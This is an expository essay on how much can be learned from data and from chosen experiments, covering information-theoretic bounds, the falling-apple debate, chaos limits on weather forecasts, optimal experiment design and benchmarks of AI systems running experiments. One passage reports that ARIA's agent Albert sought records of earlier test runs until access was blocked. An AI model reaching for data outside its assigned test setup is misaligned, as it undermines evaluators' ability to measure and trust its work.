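Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray image and, based on the image alone, writes "positive" or "negative" in the patient's file. No analysis of that word can yield more information about the cancer than the image contained. The image and the word together provide exactly as much information about the cancer as the image alone, because the word adds nothing for someone who has the image. Together they also provide at least as much as the word alone, because adding the image cannot reduce the information, so the word cannot provide more than the image.

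The inequality rules out software that recovers a face from a blurred photograph using the photograph alone. Programs that seem to do this rely on a prior, filling in details they learned from other photographs, and the face they produce may not be that of any real person. Analysis is still useful, because a bounded reasoner may be unable to use information until it is in a more convenient form.

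*Fano's inequality* concerns the choice between many hypotheses. If M hypotheses are equally likely at first, and the data provide I bits about which one is true, then anyone who names a single hypothesis will be wrong with a probability of at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Take the 2^32 equations of the search argument, and suppose the data provide 16 bits on average. The reasoner will then name the wrong equation at least 47% of the time. The true figure may be much worse. If the 16 bits always narrow the list to 65,536 equations and no further, she will nearly always be wrong. She gets close to 47% only if the data are uneven, for example if they reveal the whole answer half the time and nothing otherwise. To be right 90% of the time, she needs at least 28 bits. (The 35.2 bits in the earlier table measure the change in the odds of the true equation, which is a different quantity.)

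The *Cramér–Rao bound* limits how precisely someone can estimate a number. If a method is right on average, whatever the true value, the variance of its estimate from n independent measurements is at least 1/(nF). Here F is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the number. If each measurement has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ, F equals 1/σ², so the standard error is at least σ/√n. With a ruler whose random error is 1 mm, 100 readings can reduce the standard error to 0.1 mm, but reducing it to 0.01 mm takes 10,000.

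No analysis can beat this rate when its conditions hold, and two of them matter a great deal in practice. First, the errors must be independent. If the ruler is 1 mm too short, averaging will not remove the mistake. Second, the method must be unbiased, and a Bayesian estimate usually isn't, because the prior pulls it towards the values the reasoner expected. A Bayesian version of the bound adds the information in the prior to the information in the measurements, so a reasoner who already knows a good deal can have a smaller average error than σ/√n.

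### The falling apple

*That Alien Message* is a story about a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and the pattern of bright and dim encodes a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 binary digits in each. The message takes about seven weeks and contains 4,194,304 digits. After ten years of study, two theories remain. The grid may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may be a *cellular automaton*, a pattern that evolves by simple rules from cell to cell.

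Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 digits are enough to rule out the second theory. A third grid, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision of the physics. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as the scientists expected. The scientists guard against theories that merely fit the data they came from by showing bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and checking how well the students' ideas predict the other 224.

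Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the superintelligence would be directly considering it. It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

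The story illustrates the claim but can't be evidence for it, since Yudkowsky decided what his scientists would find. The scientists could also use thousands of years of mathematics and physics from their own world, whereas the reasoner with the webcam starts with three pictures.

titotal reads the claim as saying that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity reasonably likely. His objections begin with what the video would show. Two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate and do not move towards each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. By Newton's law, two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart in a vacuum, would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetical slip, which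 makes no difference to the argument.)

To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner has to suppose that there is an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything visible. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, that things naturally accelerate downwards, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Even if the reasoner settles on attraction, it cannot tell from the video whether the force weakens with the square of the distance, with its cube, or not at all.

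The spaceship is a more interesting alternative explanation than titotal allows. Einstein proposed in 1907 that someone in a small closed room cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. A viewer therefore cannot tell from the video which of the two is happening, but a reasoner who noticed this and took it seriously would have made the same start as Einstein.

### Three frames in numbers

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, and someone can locate the apple in each frame to within 1 mm. She doesn't know how fast the apple was moving at the start, so she needs three positions, y₁, y₂ and y₃, to find its acceleration g:

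y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = g × (1/30 s)² ≈ 11 mm

The random errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 mm, or 22% of the result. She can conclude that g is 9.8 metres per second squared, give or take 2.2. If she initially thought every value from 0 to 100 equally likely, she has gained about 3.5 bits about g from three images that contain 22 million binary digits at ordinary webcam resolution. Even this assumes that she knows the size of a pixel in metres and the time between frames in seconds, which a reasoner with only the images would not know.

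A longer recording helps a great deal at first. With 20 frames, during which the apple falls about two metres, the smallest possible error is 0.14%. Adding frame 21, the case titotal asks about, reduces it to 0.12%, a gain of less than a fifth of a bit.

Gravity is weaker at the top of a one-metre drop than at the bottom by about three parts in ten million. Detecting this difference, the first sign that the force depends on distance, would take about a trillion three-frame recordings at each height.

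General relativity would be far harder to infer. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are roughly 7 parts in 10 billion. To reduce a 22% error to that size by averaging, she would need (0.22 / 7×10⁻¹⁰)² recordings, or about 10^17, which would take over 300 million years at ten recordings a second. The recordings would also need to be free of any shared error. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, about 2% of its weight and some 30 million times the relativistic correction.

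Even perfect recordings would not be enough to favor general relativity over Newton's theory, because Newton's theory with a very slightly heavier Earth predicts the same value of g. A reasoner could use the tenth digit of g as evidence for general relativity only if they knew the Earth's mass and radius to similar precision from some other source.

### Considering a theory and confirming it

Yudkowsky's claim does not require the video to confirm general relativity. Newton's theory and general relativity make predictions about the video that differ by too little for the camera to detect. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and the video leaves their prior odds unchanged.

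An ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis from the start, so the claim that it would be considering general relativity by the third frame is true but trivial. Whether a bounded reasoner would be considering it by then depends on how many hypotheses it can examine and in what order, and the information in the frames does not determine that.

Defenders of Yudkowsky argue that general relativity would come early in the order because its equation is short for anyone fluent in the mathematics of curved space. They say Newton's law looks simpler mainly because people learn flat geometry first. titotal replies that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, that a constant downward acceleration takes fewer still, and that anyone programming a simulated apple would use the constant. The defenders answer that ease of simulation is the wrong test, since a theory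 can be short to state but hard to calculate with. They are right about that, but the rest of the dispute is about which language to state the theories in, and there is no neutral choice.

titotal later granted that general relativity was the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. This seems to me the most useful concession in the exchange, because it locates the advantage in Einstein's earlier data.

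Other replies point out that an image contains much more than an apple's position. Shadows show where the light comes from, water drops bend it, and the colours depend on how atoms absorb it. The laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, while the images contain megabytes. A reasoner could try to work out which laws allow apples, grass and cameras to exist. Newtonian mechanics alone would not be enough, because it does not allow the chemistry they need.

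A webcam records only three numbers for each point, one for each colour filter, and no one can reconstruct a full spectrum from them. Most of the data describes the scene, such as the position of each blade of grass, and provides little or no information about the laws of physics. titotal also revealed that the apple and grass in his essay were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been right about our world, but not because of evidence in the pictures. One can answer that somebody in a world with real physics made them, but the reasoner would have to establish that too.

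Some people who share Yudkowsky's general view decline to defend his claim about the three frames. His broader claim, that people use their data very inefficiently, does not depend on it.

### How much an efficient reasoner gains

How much faster a better reasoner learns depends on how inefficient the others are. Suppose three reasoners receive new data every day. The first eliminates half of the remaining probability each day, which is one bit. The second eliminates a quarter, or log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The third gains only a hundredth of a bit.

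| Gain per day | Days to narrow a billion hypotheses to one | Time relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 30 | 1 |
| 0.415 bits | 72 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 bits | 2,990 | 100 |

The ratios stay the same however many hypotheses there are. If human scientists resemble the second reasoner, a perfect reasoner would need a little under half as much data. If they resemble the third, 99% of the information in their existing records is unused, and a better reasoner could make great progress without new measurements. In both cases, a better reasoner gains nothing more once it has used all the information in the data. Nobody has measured how much of the available information science as a whole uses, so Yudkowsky's "million light-years" is a guess.

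Neural networks can now forecast the weather by learning from about 40 years of past records alone, and on many common measures they outperform the best programs based on physical equations, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). Meteorologists had long doubted that this was possible, and one estimate put the requirement at about 10^30 years of data. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day that closely matched today, and people mistook the limit of that method for a limit on the data.

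The comparison makes the networks look somewhat better than they are, because they learn from *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their training data therefore already contain much of what physicists know.

### Chaos and the logarithm of precision

Weather also provides the best-known example of a limit that more intelligence might not move. In Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, the limit comes from *chaos*, which makes small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. If an error doubles at regular intervals, a forecast remains useful for

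horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by one doubling time. Forecasting twice as far ahead requires squaring the ratio in the brackets.

Heninger (2023) analyses a pinball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. A player who measured the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces. Measuring it ten thousand times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add only six more. Quantum uncertainty prevents any further improvement.

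Better reasoning reduces only the error that comes from poor calculation or a poor model. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, just as climate scientists can describe a typical July without forecasting a particular day. In some systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the human brain is partly like this, which would make people harder to predict and manipulate, but they say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty.

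A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that chaotic systems are also easy to steer, because a tiny push in the right place has large effects later. Someone who keeps measuring the pinball and nudging it can correct each error before it grows. To do this, she needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, new bits of information about its position at every bounce. The commenter agreed that without steering, measurements of any finite precision allow prediction only for a limited time.

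The logarithmic rule may overstate how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* retells the popular version of the butterfly effect, in which a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and sets off a tornado in Texas a week later. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had found this kind of sensitivity in 1963 in a model with only three equations. Such a model follows the logarithmic rule, so enough digits of precision would extend the forecast to any date. In 1969 Lorenz described a worse possibility, in which errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms and spread to larger scales. If the first halving of the error extends the forecast by a day, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before, then no amount of precision will extend it by more than two days in total.

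### Testing the two-week limit

Many meteorologists believe that this effect limits forecasts of daily weather to about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 study, which found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. Later simulations put the limit at 15 to 20 days.

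Vonich and Hakim tested it with GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own output to predict the next six hours. They began with the reanalysis for a day in 2020 and used GraphCast to forecast the following days. They compared the forecast with what had happened, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce it. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then longer periods.

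They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year, fitting 14 days of weather from each. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they fitted 32 days. Those forecasts were useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and statistically better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in reanalyses. Vonich and Hakim conclude that starting states exist from which skilful forecasts run far beyond two weeks, and that the atmosphere is probably at least that predictable at large scales.

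None of these was a forecast in the ordinary sense, because Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state after seeing the later weather. A chaotic model can follow an enormous number of paths, and someone who knows the later weather may find a path that resembles it even if the real starting state did not determine it. Vonich and Hakim note that they adjusted only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match, which makes a lucky fit less likely. But weather changes little in six hours, so far fewer of the matched numbers are independent than this figure suggests.

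The fit also needed far more precision than any weather instrument has. In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day, so a change in the seventh digit of the starting state grows to the size of the first digit in about 20 days. To fit more than 14 days, Vonich and Hakim had to store numbers to about 16 digits instead of the usual seven.

They then gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the reanalysis, both models should have benefited. Four days ahead, GraphCast's error was 62% lower, but Pangu-Weather's was only 21% lower, its largest improvement. This was partly because Pangu-Weather could accept only some of the adjusted numbers. An earlier trial on a single heatwave had shown similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not.

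In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) investigated what the adjustments had corrected. They adjusted the network instead of the starting state, and the forecasts improved by about as much. Combinations of the two worked equally well. The improvement in GraphCast's forecasts, however large, therefore cannot show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

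To separate errors in the starting state from faults in GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim also tested changes to the starting state on a second model, Pangu-Weather. They accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise changed only GraphCast. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. Many of the original adjustments had apparently compensated for faults in GraphCast.

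### Forecasts without butterflies

Very small errors grow rapidly in physics-based weather models, as Lorenz described, but not in GraphCast and similar neural networks. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the networks may be right, and that small eddies affect large weather systems less than meteorologists believed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead suggest that the networks don't show this growth because their training data leave out the small eddies.

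They tested this in a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where they could control exactly what data each network received. They trained 12 networks of the same design. Those given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, showed no butterfly effect. Those given all the variables at short intervals did show a similar effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather follows the same pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that takes one-hour steps does so for only 2.0 days.

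Networks can do better with less data without violating the data processing inequality, because they are not ideal reasoners. An ideal reasoner with the full record could always ignore the fast variables, so the extra data could do her no harm. A network that models every eddy makes small errors, which grow as they feed into its next step. A network that is given only the large scales learns the average effect of the eddies and avoids those errors.

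Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. These predictions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts of the future. In the real atmosphere, friction and mixing erase information about earlier states, so small errors should grow very rapidly when the equations are run in reverse. The networks have evidently learned a smoother system than the real one, and a long forecast horizon in that system may not apply to the atmosphere.

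Similar caution applies to how AI weather models behave over longer periods. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading ones for a simulated year. Some became unstable, drifted away from realistic weather or stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable ones tended to remove noise from their inputs, which would also damp the small disturbances that Lorenz was concerned about.

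Vonich and Hakim's results count against treating two weeks as a proven limit for every forecaster, but they do not show that anyone could forecast a month ahead. A forecaster would have to find a suitable starting state using only measurements made before the forecast begins, and Vonich and Hakim say they do not yet have a way to do this.

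## Choosing the next observation

An archive of weather records or a video of a falling apple contains limited information, however well someone analyses it. A reasoner who can choose what to observe next may learn much faster, because some observations reveal far more about her question than others do.

### The value of free evidence

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a reasoner can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published an early form of the argument in 1931.

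The doctor who has felt a lump and gives her patient a 20% chance of cancer has to decide whether to order a biopsy. If a missed cancer does 70 points of harm and a needless biopsy does 30, a biopsy is worthwhile only when the probability of cancer is above 30%. If she decides now, she will skip it, with an expected harm of 0.2 × 70 = 14 points. If she looks at a mammogram first, she will order a biopsy after a positive result, which raises the probability to 71%, and skip it after a negative one, which lowers it to 2.7%. Of all such patients, 2% have a cancer that the mammogram misses and 7.2% have a false alarm. The expected harm with a mammogram is therefore 0.02 × 70 + 0.072 × 30, or about 3.6 points.

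Good's proof is short. A reasoner who looks first can still choose the act she would have chosen without looking, whatever she sees, and on average this gives her the same expected utility as before. She can also switch to a better act after some of the results. Writing a for an act, e for a result and EU for expected utility:

max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × (max over a of EU(a | e))

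Expected harm is the same with or without a test when no result would change the doctor's choice. For a woman from the general population, with a 1% chance of cancer, a positive mammogram raises the probability only to 9.2%. The doctor will skip the biopsy whatever the result, so the expected harm is 0.7 points either way.

The proof assumes that the reasoner will condition on the result and then choose the best act. A doctor who overestimated the chance of cancer as badly as most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists did would order a biopsy for every woman who tested positive. In the general population, this would raise the expected harm from 0.7 points to 2.7, and the doctor would do less harm if she never saw the mammogram.

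"Free" must mean without delay or worry as well as without expense, and looking must not alter the facts on which the decision depends. A woman whose insurer will learn whatever she learns may have good reason to refuse a free genetic test, because taking it could change her premium. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the usual unqualified statement of the theorem clearly false. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxed one of the theorem's conditions by extending the result to evidence that leaves the reasoner unsure what she saw, provided she updates by Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of conditioning.

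### Expected information gain

Good's theorem favours looking over not looking, but it doesn't rank one observation above another. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment with the highest *expected information gain* (EIG), the average reduction in uncertainty that the reasoner predicts it will bring. If θ is the unknown quantity, x the experiment and y its result, then

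EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | x) × H(θ | y, x)

This is the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the result, so one can also calculate it the other way round:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ P(θ) × H(y | θ, x)

The first term is her uncertainty about the result, and the second is how uncertain she would be, on average, if she knew the truth. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with made-up figures for 20 Questions, in which one player tries to identify a person by asking questions. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because the answer is hard to predict but would be almost as hard to predict if the player knew who the person was.

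Suppose the doctor can choose between the mammogram and an imaginary scan that detects only 60% of cancers but gives false positives for just 1% of healthy women. For the patient with the lump, the mammogram's result has an entropy of 0.81 bits, of which 0.44 would remain if the doctor knew whether she had cancer, so the gain is 0.37 bits. By the same calculation, the scan's gain is 0.55 − 0.26 = 0.29 bits. The table includes the results for a woman from the general population and shows how much each test lowers the expected harm.

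| | Gain at 1% prior | Gain at 20% prior | Harm avoided at 1% prior | Harm avoided at 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 0.026 bits | 0.37 bits | 0 points | 10.4 points |
| Scan | 0.028 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.12 points | 8.2 points |

The mammogram is the better test for the patient with the lump, and the scan is slightly better for the other woman. Because the ranking depends on the prior, a reasoner has to recalculate it after every result. At a prior of 1%, the two tests provide nearly the same amount of information, but only the scan is useful for the decision, because a positive scan raises the probability of cancer to 38%, above the level that justifies a biopsy. Information gain is a sensible guide until a reasoner knows what she will use the knowledge for, after which expected utility is better.

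Choosing the largest gain at each step can also miss a better sequence of observations. Checking which of two instruments is faulty gives a physicist no information about the quantity she wants to measure, so its immediate gain is zero, but it may make her next reading far more informative. The formula also relies on her own hypotheses and likelihoods. If none of her hypotheses is true, she may keep choosing experiments that distinguish efficiently between two wrong ones.

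### Ten questions or a thousand

A chemist wants to find the temperature at which a compound breaks down. She knows it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the compound survives at one temperature. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, starting at 500 degrees, each answer halves the range, and ten tests narrow it to less than one degree.

If she tests at random temperatures, she needs about a thousand tests to get as close. With n random tests, the nearest one above the true value is on average about 1,000/(n + 1) degrees away. After a hundred tests, she has typically narrowed the range to about 20 degrees, so the next test has only about a 2% chance of landing inside it and narrowing it further. Spacing the tests evenly in advance would still take 999 tests. Most of the saving therefore comes from choosing each test based on earlier results,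 which computer scientists call *active learning*.

Errors reduce the advantage without removing it. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, it provides at most 0.53 bits, so she needs at least about 19 tests.

How much it helps to choose observations also depends on the hypotheses. Suppose that at most one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated, and a technician can test only one sample at a time. Each clean result rules out only one possibility, so if no sample is contaminated, she has to test all 1,000 to be sure. Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in 2005 that the same difficulty arises when a learner has to find a straight line that separates two kinds of points in a plane. If the points lie around a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. For some lines, a learner who chooses which points to ask about therefore needs roughly as many answers as one given answers about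 random points.

If the technician can mix water from several samples and test the mixture, however, ten tests are enough. She first tests a mixture of 500 samples, then keeps halving the remaining candidates, as the chemist did. Her hypotheses are the same as before, but she can now run tests that split them evenly. With yes-or-no questions, no method can guarantee to separate N hypotheses in fewer than log₂ N questions. How close a reasoner can get to that minimum depends on which questions she can ask.

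### When to stop

Experimenters often fix the number of observations in advance. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed an alternative for the American military, the *sequential probability ratio test*. To decide between two hypotheses, the experimenter adds up the bits of evidence as they arrive and stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. If she accepts a probability α of wrongly rejecting the first hypothesis and β of wrongly rejecting the second, the limits are approximately log₂((1 − β)/α) in favour of the second and log₂((1 − α)/β) in favour of the first.

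Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and an experimenter accepts a 5% chance of error either way. A sequential test stops when the total evidence for either hypothesis reaches a limit of log₂ 19, or 4.25 bits. Each head adds 0.26 bits in favour of the biased coin, and each tail subtracts 0.32. The test takes about 130 tosses on average, whichever hypothesis is true, because the total moves towards the correct limit by an average of 0.029 bits per toss. A test with a fixed number of tosses would need about 265. At common error rates, sequential tests typically need about half as many observations as fixed-length tests.

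In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as these needs fewer observations on average, under either hypothesis. Their proof begins with an experimenter who has a prior and assigns a loss to each observation and each kind of mistake. Her posterior contains everything in the past data that bears on whether to continue. When it is close to 0 or 1, further observations would add more loss than they are expected to prevent, so continuing is worthwhile only within a single interval between these extremes. She therefore minimizes her expected loss by stopping when the posterior leaves the interval, which is the same as setting two limits on the accumulated evidence.

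They then showed that for any pair of limits and any prior, some choice of penalties for observations and errors makes stopping at those limits the rule with the lowest expected total penalty. Suppose a rival test had error rates no higher than this rule's and took fewer observations on average when the coin was fair. An experimenter who was almost certain that the coin was fair would then expect a lower total penalty from the rival, which contradicts the first result. The same argument works for the biased coin.

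Stopping in this way differs from checking the data until they look convincing. Someone who repeats an ordinary 5% significance test after every toss will eventually declare any fair coin biased. Wald's test avoids this because, if the coin is fair, the likelihood ratio in favour of bias averages 1 at every stage, so the chance that it ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19.

The guarantee covers only the two hypotheses in the test. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the evidence barely favors either hypothesis, and the test takes over 200 tosses on average. With error rates of 0.1%, it would take about 1,170 tosses on average, while a fixed sample would need about 940.

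### Measurements that change the limit

Measuring quantum systems together can save far more than mixing water samples does. A *qubit*, the quantum counterpart of a binary digit, has incompatible properties, meaning that measuring one disturbs the others. An experimenter who wants to know many such properties usually prepares many copies of a system, measures each separately and combines the results on an ordinary computer. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science* in 2022) compares this method with keeping copies in a quantum memory and measuring them jointly. It proves the following for a system of n qubits.

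| Task | Experiments needed with separate measurements | Experiments needed with quantum storage and processing |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the size of one property, chosen from a very large set | At least about 2^n | A constant number |
| Predict a feature of the main component of a noisy state | At least about 2^(n/2) | A constant number |
| Predict what a physical process does to typical inputs | At least about 2^n | A number that grows as a power of n |

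The limits on separate measurements hold even if the experimenter chooses each measurement based on earlier results and has unlimited ordinary computing power.

In the first task, each property is a product of simple measurements, one per qubit. When two properties are incompatible, reversing their order changes the sign of their product. When the experimenter measures two copies together, the sign changes once for each copy and the changes cancel, so she can measure all the properties of the pair at once. She learns the square of each value, which gives its size but not its sign.

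Huang and colleagues tested this on Google's Sycamore, a superconducting quantum processor, using up to 40 qubits: 20 for the system and 20 for the memory. They prepared a state in which one hidden property had a value of 0.95 or −0.95. After the measurements ended, they named two properties, and a neural network had to determine which had the larger absolute value. They trained the network on noise-free simulations of fewer than eight qubits, then gave it real data from systems of up to 20 qubits. It reached 70% accuracy with at most 500 joint experiments, even though the processor misread individual qubits 3% to 7% of the time. With separate measurements, 5,000 experiments were not enough for 70% accuracy on any system of ten or more qubits.

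McClean and Huang (2022) put the saving for 20 qubits at a factor of 10,000 in *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments*, a summary for Google's research blog. This figure must come from calculation, because the team's separate measurements reached 70% accuracy only on systems of up to eight qubits.

In the second test, Huang and colleagues ran 180 physical processes that would look the same if time ran backwards and 180 that would not. The largest had nearly 1,400 operations. They gave the results to a program that sorts data without being told the categories. The program separated the two kinds cleanly when it had data from joint measurements, but found no difference between them when it had data from separate measurements.

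These were tests of the method, not discoveries about nature, because the team produced the unknown states and processes inside the same quantum computer that measured them. McClean and Huang note that a real application would need better quantum sensors and a way to transfer what the sensors detect, intact, to a quantum computer.

Liu, Brunel and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform*, used pulses of light instead, to learn the pattern of random shifts that a process made to the pulses' strength and phase. They sent one pulse of each entangled pair through the process, kept the other aside, and measured the two together. For a process affecting 100 pulses, they needed about ten million samples, which took about 15 minutes to collect. They estimate that the same method without entanglement would need 7 × 10^18 samples, which would take more than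 20 million years.

That estimate extrapolates from smaller cases and from one method. For a different task, telling two families of processes apart, Liu and colleagues could compare their results with a proven limit on every method that doesn't use entanglement. With 100,000 samples of 120 pulses each, they were right 56% of the time, only a little better than guessing, but any method without entanglement would have needed at least 1.6 × 10^14 samples to do as well. They collected their samples in 12 seconds, and at that rate collecting 1.6 × 10^14 would take over 600 years.

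### AI systems that ask questions

The doctor and the chemist had short lists of hypotheses and tests. Scientists usually have to think of both, and several groups have measured how well language models do this.

Choudhury and colleagues found that models play 20 Questions poorly when simply told to ask good questions. Even GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, often considered people whom earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too soon. Their method has the model list possible answers, removes those that conflict with the replies, and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions, and the method selects the one with the highest expected information gain. This raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points and never lowered it. The models could already suggest useful questions, so much of their difficulty was in tracking the evidence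 and choosing which question to ask.

For *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated studies, with tasks such as locating the source of a signal or tracking the spread of a disease. Because they had written the simulations, they could estimate the information gain of any experiment and compare a model's choice with the best of 100 random ones. Of the six models tested, all now old, GPT-4o came closest to this standard. Telling the models what a study was about often made their predictions worse. In the signal task, for example, a model might assume that the signal faded evenly in all directions from the centre of the map, and keep that assumption after further measurements.

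The best of 100 random experiments is an imperfect standard, because it may be far from the best possible experiment. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which combines a language model with Bayesian experimental design, also leaves out two of the ten studies because they use a language model in place of human participants. The paper argues that an experimenter in those studies is uncovering that model's preferences instead of a mechanism.

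### Experiments in invented worlds

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, so that models had to experiment rather than rely on physics they had already learned. The worlds included invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. In each round, a model chose where to place particles and received noisy records of their motion. To pass, it had to predict the paths of new particles to within 10% on a standardised measure of squared error and score at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation of the law.

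Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt at each and 50% with five, while GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. Both did better when they chose their own experiments than when the positions of the particles were random. The open models gained little from choosing, which suggests they were not using their experiments to test anything in particular. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its pass rate hardly improved after four rounds, while Claude's kept rising up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

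Many of the failures came from doing too few experiments. In one case, a model missed a force that varied over time because it had measured at too few moments. An earlier Claude model graded the explanations and might have favoured Claude, although it gave GPT-5.5 higher marks when there were fewer rounds. The models also ran at default settings, and more computing time might have improved their results.

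*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a similar test. ARIA's system, Albert, divides the work among several copies of a language model. One copy explores, one proposes hypotheses and experiments, one chooses which to pursue, and one carries out the experiment. ARIA placed Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules and three to six instruments, for up to 24 hours.

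Results varied widely between worlds. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of causes and effects, which required the kind of intervention the next section examines, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and no model found all five in any of them. ARIA's scoring was generous because it counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise false rules, so extra guesses could not lower a model's score.

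In ARIA's second test, Alloy, Albert had to find the best material it could make from 40 compounds, and it was charged for every experiment. ARIA ran the test 50 times with each of four models in each of several configurations. Some versions of Albert could write their own programs, some could keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, and some could do both. These additions helped surprisingly little. Sometimes a program helped with the search, but sometimes Albert spent most of the run debugging it. In early trials, Albert also looked for the records of previous runs. This would have been sensible in a real laboratory, but it spoiled the comparison, so ARIA blocked access to them.

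Unlike these two groups, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, didn't tell their models that there were laws to find. They let the models handle objects and build tools in worlds where, for instance, heavier things might fall more slowly, and let them choose what to investigate. The models failed to investigate some anomalies and only partly identified the altered laws. Expected information gain is of limited help here, because someone who doesn't yet suspect that the law is different will see little reason to test it.

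### Designing the apparatus

In these tests, people decided in advance what the instruments could do. Since 2016, Mario Krenn's research group has used computers to design the apparatus itself, starting with a search program that proposed new optical experiments for entangling particles of light. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) describes the group's more recent work, in which Sören Arlt and colleagues trained a small language model on examples that pair a quantum state with an experiment that produces it. Given a family of states, the model writes a program that describes how to build an experiment for any member of the family, however many particles it involves.

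The researchers tried the model on 20 families. It found valid designs for six, four already known and two new. For one family that physicists had already solved, it also found a design that worked in a completely different way. The model cannot check its own designs, so the researchers checked them by simulation. This was possible because physicists already know how the optical components behave. Nobody has yet built the new experiments.

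## Intervention and randomisation

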